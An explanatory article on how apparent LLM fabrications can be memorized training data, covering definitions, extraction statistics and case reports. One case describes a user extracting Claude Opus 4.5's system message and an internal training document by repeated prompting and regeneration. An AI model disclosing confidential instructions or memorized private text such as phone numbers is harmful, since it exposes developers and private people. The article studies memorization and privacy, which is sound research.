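# When apparent AI fabrications are memorized training data

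## What counts as fabrication and what counts as memorization

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes write text that is false or has no source that a reader can find. People usually call such output a hallucination and assume that the model made it up. Often it did, but a model also stores part of the text it learned from, so a sentence that looks made up may repeat an obscure web page, a mistaken one, or a passage that belongs to a different question. The difference matters in practice because a false date copied from a bad website is a problem with the data, and an accurate copy of someone's private letter is a problem even if everything in it is true.

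### One process, two results

A model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software running the model picks the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, the model processes a vast body of general text, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Post-training then shapes behaviour, such as following instructions or declining to answer.

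OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) starts from two observations. Pretraining text isn't labeled true or false, and some facts don't follow patterns. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a birthday can't be inferred this way. A model can memorize the date if it appears often enough in the training text. If the date never appears, the model still assigns a probability to every date in the calendar and outputs one of them. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Kalai, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

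Post-training can teach a model to decline instead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this works in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that is active by default makes the model reply that it lacks the information. Familiar names suppress that circuit, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features by hand, the model said that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but the finding fits the behaviour well.

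### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" in two ways, and *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) describes both. A factuality hallucination is a false claim about the world, regardless of the input. A faithfulness hallucination is a departure from a source that the output should follow, even if the output is true.

A true statement can count as a hallucination if the source text does not contain it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A GPT model's summary refers to the "2016 London mayoral election". The year is correct, but the researchers class it as a hallucination because the article never gives it. The model presumably had the year from pretraining.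 The same sentence calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP who does not exist, and the researchers class that as a hallucination too.

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 summaries written by the model BART. About 15.5 percent were absent from the source article but true, and 14.8 percent were absent and false. Maynez and colleagues had earlier found that over 90 percent of such additions were wrong. However, they annotated stretches of text, whereas Cao and colleagues annotated single entities, and most of their systems had no pretraining. The one pretrained system they annotated had the highest share of true additions. Cao and colleagues' annotators also labelled an entity false if they found nothing online to confirm or refute it,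 so an accurate detail from a source that search engines do not reach would be counted as false.

From here on, hallucination means output that is false, or unsupported by the input it should follow, whatever its origin. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela et al., 2025) uses nearly the same definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji et al., 2025) rejects it, defining a hallucination as output inconsistent with the input or the training data and treating correctness about the world as a separate matter. In its example, someone asks a model in December 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics. The model's training data ends in September 2023, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is wrong because Paris had hosted the 2024 Games, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination.

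Bang and colleagues have good reason to separate the two faults, since a single label obscures which remedy to choose. Teaching a model to abstain reduces guesses but adds no knowledge, while connecting it to a search engine supplies the newer fact. In practice, however, outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves build tests from Wikipedia on the assumption that most advanced models trained on it. The broader definition has the advantage that anyone can apply it before knowing where an error came from, and then treat the origin as a separate question.

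### Memorization, extraction, contamination

A model has memorized a specific training text when its weights hold information about that text, and the sign of this is an unusually high probability of producing it. Extraction is narrower: the memorized text actually comes out, exactly or nearly so. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, keep the two apart, and some arithmetic shows why. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

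P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99, it will produce the whole passage about 60 percent of the time. At 0.9 per token, it will do so about 0.5 percent of the time. At 0.5, the probability is about one in a quadrillion, too low for any practical number of prompts to extract the passage. But the model has still memorized the passage if that probability is far higher than it would be for a similar passage the model hadn't seen in training.

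Verbatim output doesn't prove memorization either. Cooper and colleagues pasted passages into a model's prompt, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and told it to repeat them. It repeated both sets equally well because it was copying from the prompt. "Unusually high" therefore needs a baseline, which they get by running the same test on similar text that the model wasn't trained on.

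Researchers disagree about whether memorized text is "in" the model, a question that bears on copyright law. *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a work on copyright and generative AI, argues that it is, even if prompting is the only way to reveal it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, most of them at Google, use "memorization" in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) to mean only that suitable prompts can induce near-copies of some training examples. They expressly do not mean that the model "contains" its training data.

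Contamination is material in the training set that should not be there. Test questions are the usual example, because a model trained on the answers gets a score that overstates its ability. Machine-written falsehoods are another example. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) examines models that learn from reasoning they generated themselves. Up to 55 percent of the sentences in reasoning that reached a correct answer were hallucinated, and the models later chose those false details even when they could abstain. An invented detail can therefore become training data, and a model that later repeats it is reproducing something it learned.

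### Three questions and six cases

We can classify an output by asking whether it is true, whether it is in the training data, and whether the model produced it because it was there. The examples in the table are made up.

| Case | Example | True? | In the training data? | Because of that text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate recall of an obscure source | A chatbot names a village's first lifeboat coxswain; the only record is a scanned parish newsletter from 1931 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
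| Learned falsehood | A chatbot dates a bridge to 1847, repeating a tourist website's misprint for 1874 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Misplaced recall | In a refund letter for a bakery, a chatbot includes a courier company's confidentiality notice | Not of the bakery | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated recall | A chatbot names as mayor a woman who left office after the training data ended | No longer | Yes | Yes |
| Recombination | A biography gives a chemist the birthplace of a cricketer with the same name | Not here, though it can be | Only the parts | Yes, several texts |
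| Invention | A chatbot recounts the plot of a novel that nobody wrote | No | No | No |

The answer to the second question depends on what counts as a match. Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the model could complete when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had remained in the data, and some sequences were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without memorizing them. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

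The third question is what the model would have written had it never seen the text. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab describes how the model Pythia 6.9B completed a list of medical abbreviations word for word, although that sequence occurs exactly once in its training data. The researchers also ran a copy of the model saved before training had reached that passage, and it wrote the same words. The passage was therefore not the cause of the output, even though the match looks like memorization from a single reading.

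*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for falsehoods that models learn from their training data. It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model gave a true but useless answer, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models were generally less truthful on the test, as expected if they had learned popular errors more thoroughly. The researchers had tuned many of the questions against the largest GPT-3, which could by itself produce the same trend. However, larger models did better on questions of the same form that involved no misconception, which favours the explanation that they had learned popular errors. Those models are old, and Bang and colleagues report that TruthfulQA has since leaked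 into training data, so a high score today is weak evidence that a model is truthful.

The best measurements of misplaced recall come from altered riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday; the answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which leaves nothing to solve. A model that still brings up the horse has given the answer to the original riddle. Across 30 such pairs, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9 percent on the originals and 50.7 percent on the altered versions. By contrast, 100 people averaged 50.5 percent on the originals and 80.5 percent on the altered versions.

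To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers also gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked for the rest. When a model could recite a riddle, its odds of solving the original were about two fifths higher, and its odds of solving the altered version were about a quarter lower. This is a correlation, and the models ran without extended reasoning, which might have caught some of the errors. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same kind of drop in eleven models on 149 variants of 25 well-known logic puzzles.

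Outdated recall is easy to mistake for invention, and common classifications count both as fabrication. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates them by checking a wrong answer against the full list of people who have held a post. In its example, a model asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 names Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. A name that isn't on the list would be a confabulation.

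The line between recombination and invention is the least clear. Every word of an invented biography occurs somewhere in the training data, and so do most of its phrases. A biography therefore counts as invented only if the data contains no matching statement or string, which again depends on the rule for matching. Recombination also produces many correct answers. When Claude was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's researchers observed the model internally combining two separate facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A related process can rebuild a single text. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes "mosaic memory", in which a model pieces a passage together from many overlapping near-copies.

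### Two research traditions

Researchers who study hallucination check a model's output against the world or a document in the prompt, while those who study memorization check it against the training data. Hallucination research began with tasks such as summarization, where the source is available, and later moved to open questions, where researchers use an encyclopedia or a search engine as the reference. Memorization research comes from work on computer security, privacy and, increasingly, copyright. Its main concern is that a model will reproduce text it should not, whether or not the text is true. If a chatbot gives out a private person's correct phone number, the answer counts as a success on a factuality benchmark but as a leak in a privacy study.

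The separation between research on hallucination and research on memorization shows in how scholars collect their literature. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists representative search terms for its survey, which all concern hallucination, factual inconsistency or reliability, not memorization. Gan and colleagues treat memorization as a matter of data preparation, alongside removing duplicates. One survey's search terms are modest evidence of a separation. Joint work is also difficult because checking an output for both hallucination and memorization requires the training data, which most developers of leading models do not publish.

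A few studies address both fabrication and memorization. Ravichander and colleagues first check whether statements are true, then search for them in public training datasets. They use the results to sort errors into three types by likely origin. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) treats hallucination and the leakage of training data as opposite outcomes of one learning process, determined by how often a text appears in the training data.

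How often models fabricate therefore depends on what counts as a fabrication and on the unit being counted. In the BART summaries of Cao and colleagues, about 32 percent of the entities were hallucinations in the sense of being unfaithful to the article, but fewer than half of those were false additions. Naming a former mayor as the current one counts as an error for Ravichander and colleagues but not for Bang and colleagues. Maynez and colleagues, who used the same collection of BBC articles as Cao and colleagues but different models, reported hallucinations in more than 70 percent of summaries, because a single unsupported word was enough to mark the whole sentence.

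## Case reports: outputs taken for inventions and later traced

Without access to the training data, a user who gets a strange answer usually can't trace its source. In a few cases, the source's owner came forward or outsiders reconstructed the history. The best documented case concerns a text about the model itself.

### The "soul overview" of Claude Opus 4.5

On the day in late 2025 when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss tried to extract its system message, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Several of the replies included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss went on to extract the full text, which Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, puts at 14,000 tokens. The text sets out how Claude should behave and why Anthropic builds such models.

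Weiss had good reason to suspect an invention because, by his account, Claude models since Claude 4 had often made up sections at the start of their system messages, and experienced users had learned to discount them. But this section sounded unusually specific, so he regenerated the reply ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical.

Newly composed prose does not normally repeat like that when the model samples tokens at random. A model that gives each token in a 1,000-token passage a probability of 0.99 will write that exact passage about once in 23,000 attempts. At 0.999 per token, it will do so in about 37 percent of attempts. Ten nearly identical copies therefore suggest that the model gave every token a probability very close to 1, which is unusual because most sentences can be worded in several good ways.

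Weiss compared his version with one that another user had extracted from a different starting point, and some sections matched word for word. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* reported that Reddit users also obtained snippets with identical text. Weiss then requested 20 continuations of five tokens each past the apparent end of the document and found no agreement among them. If the earlier consistency had come only from the model's high confidence when writing in this style, these continuations should have been consistent too.

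Cooper and colleagues showed that consistent wording can also come from copying text in the prompt, but the system prompt is too short for that explanation. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts a later version of the document at over 35,000 tokens, more than ten times the length of the published Opus 4.5 system prompt. The prompt is therefore roughly 3,500 tokens long, a quarter of the length of the text Weiss extracted.

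Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but most were faithful to the original.

In January 2026 Anthropic published the later version as *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Some of its wording matches the extracted text exactly. Both versions explain Anthropic's "calculated bet" in the same 28-word clause about safety-focused labs at the frontier, followed by the same reference in parentheses to the company's "core views". Elsewhere the wording differs. The extracted phrases below come from excerpts published by Willison, Gizmodo and WinBuzzer (*Anthropic Confirms 'Soul Document' Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character*, 2025).

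| Subject | Extracted in 2025 | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission | "to develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
| Why models can be unsafe | "explicitly or subtly wrong values" | "overtly or subtly harmful values" |
| Whom helpfulness serves | "for both Anthropic and for the world" | "both for Anthropic and for the world" |
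| Being obsequious | "a bad trait in people" | "an unfortunate trait at best and a dangerous one at worst" |

The extracted text was public seven weeks before the constitution, so the long exact match would be strong evidence of a real source even without Askell's statement. The match doesn't show how accurate the extraction was, because Anthropic had kept revising the document and any difference in the table could be an editor's change or a model's mistake. For example, Weiss found that the model's wording of the mission statement varied a lot after the word "develop". The published sentence no longer contains that word, so it can't show which variant was correct.

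### Vegetative electron microscopy

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that sounds like a laboratory technique. In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym pointed out the phrase on PubPeer, a forum for comments on scientific papers. He had found it in an article about removing ibuprofen from wastewater, and Springer Nature retracted the article in 2024. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov then searched for the phrase and found it in several more papers, most with authors in Iran.

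A reader could easily conclude that a careless author or a chatbot had strung together the words "vegetative electron microscopy". Investigators of scientific fraud treat odd phrases like this as possible signs of a paper mill, a business that sells fake research. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about the phrase in a 2024 paper on cellulose made by bacteria, the publisher replied that its editor-in-chief understood it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

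Magazinov suspected that "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a scanning error. In a two-column article from 1959, "vegetative" is in the left column, directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that reads straight across the page joins them. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces the phrase to two such papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*. It also describes an unrelated error in two Iranian papers, which used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. They apparently meant scanning electron microscopy, a common method, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. A correction by the publisher MDPI supports this account, because it replaced "vegetative" with "scanning" in one of the affected articles.

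To test whether language models had learned the phrase, the Queensland researchers gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently continued with "vegetative electron microscopy", while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. With a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times more likely than the next prediction. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. After comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers concluded that the phrase most likely entered it through Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages.

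That is an inference from the models' behaviour, because Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes and few researchers outside large companies can work with all of it. The comparison between models is also imperfect, because GPT-3 is more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and larger models retain more rare text. The phrase could have been in GPT-2's training data without GPT-2 learning it. A cleaner test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with the phrase and one without.

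Even so, the evidence that GPT-3 learned the phrase from its data is good. The phrase predates the model, the scanning error explains how the words came together, and a model is unlikely to produce this combination when sensible alternatives are available. The phrase is therefore a learned falsehood that arose by accident, unlike "bixonimania", a fake disease that researchers planted online. It is less certain that chatbots put the phrase into the 22 papers that Snoswell and colleagues counted on Google Scholar. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, which is consistent with chatbot use, but authors also copy from one another, and the papers from 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3.

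### Google's "basilar ganglia"

In 2024 Google introduced Med-Gemini, a family of medical models, with a research paper that included reports on head scans. In one example the model noticed damage that a radiologist had missed, and described it as an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is tissue that has died for lack of blood. There is no brain structure called the basilar ganglia, though the basal ganglia help control movement and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem.

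The neurologist Bryan Moore noticed the error and told Google. According to The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Google then changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without announcing the edit, and its employees told Moore that the word was a typo. After Moore criticized the edit publicly, Google restored the original output and added an explanation. In the caption, which is still in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024), Google calls "basilar" a common mis-transcription of "basal" that the model "has learned from the training data".

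Google's explanation is plausible. Med-Gemini trained on medical images with free-text labels, radiologists dictate many of their reports, and "basal" and "basilar" sound alike. If "basilar ganglia" appears often in those reports, the model repeated an error it had learned. But the model could also have combined "basilar artery" with "basal ganglia", in which case the error is a recombination. Counting the training reports that contain "basilar ganglia" would do much to decide between the two explanations, but Google's caption gives neither a count nor an example. Google is in a position to know, but it also had an interest in making the mistake look minor.

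Doctors who spoke to The Verge were not convinced that the error was a typo. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, said he was "much more likely to believe" that it was a hallucination. It could be both, since a misspelling that the model copied from many reports would still name a body part that doesn't exist. For a patient, the origin of the error matters less than whether a doctor notices it. Google's paper had more than 50 authors, and none of them caught the error before publication.

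### A private person's phone number

In June 2025 a user in the UK asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the event as a disclosure of personal data.

The number looked invented because it had nothing to do with the train company. It belonged to a real person, but that does not prove that the model had memorized it. A British mobile number consists of 07 and nine further digits, which allows a billion combinations, and tens of millions of them are in use. A number made up at random would therefore have a several percent chance of belonging to somebody. With so many people using chatbots, some made-up numbers are bound to match real ones. The OECD entry mentions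 neither a search of the training data nor a comparison with similar numbers, so the model may have recalled the number from its training data or made up one that happened to be in use.

A link between the right name and the right number is far better evidence, because chance can't explain a match between a particular person and a particular ten-digit number. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) describes asking several chatbots for his own number. ChatGPT gave one that he had used for many years before moving abroad, along with an old address. Novak recognized the apparent source, a PDF of a public-records request that he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. But he also describes ChatGPT as searching for the information, so the number may have come from a web page that the system opened during the conversation rather than from memorized training data.

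In another case from 2026, Google's Gemini repeatedly gave strangers an Israeli software developer's phone number as the customer service number for the company PayBox. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* attributes such answers to contact details "buried deep in training data". Independent random guesses are very unlikely to produce the same number repeatedly, but the repetition does not show why Gemini produced that number or connected it with PayBox.

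### The Guardian articles that nobody wrote

People also make the opposite mistake and take invented text for a real source. In 2023 a researcher came across a reference to a Guardian article, supposedly a few years old, that the newspaper could not find. MediaPost's *Fake 'Guardian' Article Attributed To ChatGPT, Publication Forms AI Working Group* reports that the Guardian searched extensively and asked the journalist named as its author. According to Chris Moran, the newspaper's head of editorial innovation, even that journalist found it believable that the article existed.

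More enquiries came from researchers and students looking for articles that ChatGPT had cited. Tobitt reports in *Generative AI and The Guardian* that the citations looked right because they paired plausible headlines with real journalists who covered the subject. A missing article didn't prove that ChatGPT had invented it, since newspapers sometimes take stories down. The Guardian searched its archives and then its lists of deleted stories, and concluded that the articles had never existed.

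A newspaper can reach such a conclusion because it has a record of everything it has published. Few other potential sources have a complete record, so a failed search usually shows only that the text isn't in the places someone looked. The Guardian's archive also can't show what was in ChatGPT's training data, and the model might have repeated a false reference from another website. Such repetition is unlikely to account for a whole series of articles. Recombination is a better explanation, since the model had presumably seen many real Guardian headlines with their writers' names.

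Moran worried that readers would suspect the newspaper of secretly removing articles on sensitive subjects. Futurism lists similar cases from the same period. ChatGPT gave a journalist links and citations connecting the AI researcher Kate Crawford with criticism of the podcaster Lex Fridman. Crawford said they were all fabricated. ChatGPT also gave USA Today reporters citations for studies on guns and child mortality that it had made up.

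### Repetition as a clue

Repetition is the easiest clue in these cases for an outsider to use, because it requires no access to the training data. The chatbot that gave three different birthdays for OpenAI's Adam Kalai was evidently guessing, while Claude's ten near-identical copies pointed towards a stored text. But repetition does not prove memorization, because a model can also produce the same invention every time.

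The simplest reason is that software set to always pick the most likely token will generally produce the same output from the same prompt, whether or not the model memorized it. Repetition is evidence of memorization only if the software draws tokens at random, and it is stronger evidence if a different prompt also produces the same wording, as happened when Weiss compared his text with another user's.

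The length of the repeated text also matters. A name is only a few tokens long, so a moderate preference is enough to make it recur. For instance, chatbots repeatedly name characters Elias in the stories they write, and this need not come from any particular story. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten users will receive it, whatever the reason for the preference. But a 14,000-token document has thousands of places where the wording could differ, so a general preference for certain phrases is a much poorer explanation of near-perfect agreement.

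Weiss conceded that he could not rule out a "consistent hallucination", although he thought it unlikely. Formulaic writing is the main concern, since a model may word a standard disclaimer the same way every time without having memorized any one copy. To test this, someone could ask the model for a nonexistent document of the same kind and length, regenerate it ten times under the same settings, and count the differences. If the fictitious document varied as little as the "soul overview" did, the overview's consistency would be weak evidence that it was memorized.

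Varied output doesn't prove that a model invented something. The opening sentence of the "soul overview" came out in several versions, although the document behind it was real. A model that has stored a passage only weakly may reproduce it once in hundreds of attempts and paraphrase it the rest of the time, so ten attempts would probably miss it. Output that is repeated consistently can still be wrong. Models from two companies consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", probably because they had learned from the same faulty text.

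### Why these cases give no rate

A single well-documented case, such as the soul document or the nonsense phrase, is enough to show that output that looks invented can come from training data. These cases can't show how often this happens, because the cases that become public are not a random sample. Someone has to investigate, and usually someone has to have the record that settles the question. Askell could confirm the source of the "soul overview" because she had worked on it. If Anthropic had said nothing and published no constitution, many readers would probably still think the text was an elaborate hallucination.

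Selection biases the published cases in both directions. Memorized text goes unnoticed when nobody recognizes the source, which makes memorization look rarer than it is. But a supposed hallucination that turns out to be a secret document is much more newsworthy than another wrong date, and few people write up an ordinary invention after a search finds no source. Comparing the number of traced cases with the number of confirmed inventions would therefore mostly reflect what journalists and researchers find interesting.

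Estimating a rate requires collecting outputs before knowing which are remarkable. The Scandinavian publisher Schibsted did something like this when it tested AI summaries of its own articles. Tobitt reports that 10 percent of the time the summaries included material absent from the source, "whether accurate or not". That figure covers routine output as well as striking failures, but checking summaries against the articles can't show whether the added material came from training data or the model invented it.

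## Extraction studies: what proves memorization and how much text is reproduced

In extraction studies, researchers take a text that they know or suspect was in the training data and check whether the model can produce it, whereas case reports start with a strange output and trace it back to its source. Researchers can test thousands of passages, including ones too ordinary to attract press coverage, and calculate how often the model reproduces them. Plaintiffs often cite these studies in copyright cases, and Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI.

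### Continuing a known text

In the basic test, researchers give the model the beginning of a passage and compare its continuation with the real ending. The beginning and ending are often 50 tokens each. The software usually picks the most likely token at every step, so a passage either always passes or always fails.

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how often the text would come out in normal use, when the software draws tokens at random. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the exact ending. Since they already had the ending, running the model once gave the probability of each token in it. They worked mainly with Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Llama 1 30B gave the second half of a quotation from *The Great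 Gatsby* a probability of about 35 percent. A user who supplied the first half would need about three attempts, on average, to get the rest word for word.

A match must be fairly long to count as evidence of memorization. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Chance matches quickly become rare as the text gets longer. If a fluent model gives each token of an unfamiliar passage a probability of 0.6, it will match 10 tokens about once in 165 attempts, but 50 tokens only about once in 120 billion.

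The 50-token minimum is a convention, and using it can lead researchers to count text that wasn't memorized and miss text that was. A model can continue a list of Roman numerals for hundreds of tokens without having memorized that particular list. A random 20-character password is much shorter than 50 tokens, but no model would reproduce it without having memorized it.

A bad procedure can also produce matches that aren't evidence of memorization. One earlier research team treated a text as memorized if a computer search could find a prompt, shorter than the text, that made the model write it. The search found such a prompt for a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, then also found a prompt for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the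 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. Llama 2 may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this test can't show that, because it also succeeded on Brunson's remark.

### The matched comparison

The remedy is the comparison with unseen text, which researchers had previously run as an informal check. In 2026 Cooper and colleagues turned it into a statistical test with four steps:

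1. Choose the passages to test, called candidates, and a number N of controls. The controls should resemble the candidates in source, format and length, but the model must not have trained on them or on close copies of them.
2. Give the model the beginning of each passage and calculate the probability of its real ending, by multiplying the probabilities of the ending's tokens. This is the passage's score.
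3. For each candidate, count the controls that score at least as high, and calculate a p-value.
4. Claim that the model memorized the candidate only if the p-value is no higher than a false-positive rate fixed in advance.

The formula for the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

If one of 99 controls scores as high as the candidate, the p-value is (1 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.02. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself. If the candidate were another unseen passage, it would be equally likely to land at any of the 100 ranks, so it would reach the top two 2 percent of the time. This result supports a claim of memorization at a false-positive rate of 5 percent, but not at 1 percent. With 99 controls the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so a threshold below 1 percent requires more controls.

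A p-value of 0.02 means that an unseen passage would score at least this well 2 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the model never memorized the passage. The difference matters when researchers test many passages, because testing 5,000 unseen passages at a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly identify about 50 as memorized.

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They first used the simple version, in which the software always picks the most likely token. With endings of 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the unseen ones. Predictability alone would therefore account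 for about 24 percent of the apparent extractions. These figures don't show which matches were false positives, but a study that tested only training text would have counted them all as memorization.

With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 0.74 percent of the training passages and one of the 5,000 controls. For one match, the formula gives 2/5,001, or 0.04 percent. The text of that control turned out to be in the training data, so even this match wasn't a coincidence.

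Long endings reveal more memorization than short ones when false positives are controlled, even though the model reproduces ten times as many short endings. When the researchers used probabilities as scores and limited false positives to about 0.1 percent, they could attribute 2.64 percent of the 50-token endings to memorization but only 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones. The model often assigns short endings a high probability even in text it has not seen, so a 10-token ending needs a probability of about 0.95 to be attributed to memorization, while a 50-token ending needs only about 9 in a million.

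The result depends on how well the controls match the candidates. Wikipedia entries dated 2024 are more likely to cover recent people and events, which a model trained on older text knows less about. That alone might make their endings harder to predict, which would make memorization look more common than it is. Training text accidentally included among the controls has the opposite effect, because it raises the threshold that candidates must exceed. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their matching is a best effort.

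### Thresholds for single books

The p-value applies to passages drawn at random from a large collection. A single book offers no such collection, so Cooper and colleagues compared the book with a newer one by the same author. They paired *The Hunger Games*, which Llama 3.1 had trained on, with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which was published after the model's training data ended. They scored overlapping 50-token endings throughout both books and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold. Beforehand, they removed quotations of older works, because *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and the poem was presumably in the model's training data.

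For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for four such pairs lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A 50-token ending reaches 10⁻²¹ if its tokens have a typical probability of about 0.38 each. None of the authors' new prose was more predictable than that. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage in the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, exceeded the threshold.

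Each threshold comes from a single control book, so it has no estimated false-positive rate, and a different control might have contained a slightly more predictable passage. But when the researchers made the thresholds 100,000 times stricter, the shares for the first three books fell only to 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 percent.

### Can a model complete text it never saw?

Liu and colleagues deleted sequences from the training data and retrained their models, which still completed about 40 percent of the deleted sequences. If a model can write a text word for word without having trained on it, extracting that text seems to be weak evidence that it was in the training data.

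Cooper and colleagues reply that most of this text wasn't really unseen, because near-duplicates had stayed in the data. Liu and colleagues' own results support this. They checked a random sample of the sequences that models could still complete after deletion, and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. They report no case in which a model did more than rebuild a text from such copies or continue a simple pattern. The endings they tested were also only 25 tokens long, half the usual minimum.

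The two teams disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since their main points can both be true. Percy Liang of Stanford is an author of both papers. Liu and colleagues show that searching for identical strings is a poor way to decide whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues argue that extraction is good evidence of memorization, as long as close copies count as training text and researchers also test unseen text.

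Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They took texts too recent for the models to have seen, including a post about tokens by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each by replacing many tokens with random ones. They then trained existing models further on these copies. Even with half the tokens replaced, a model with only 0.5 billion weights learned to reproduce Karpathy's post word for word. No long stretch of the post appears in that training data, so a search for matching strings would find nothing, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that the model had invented the text.

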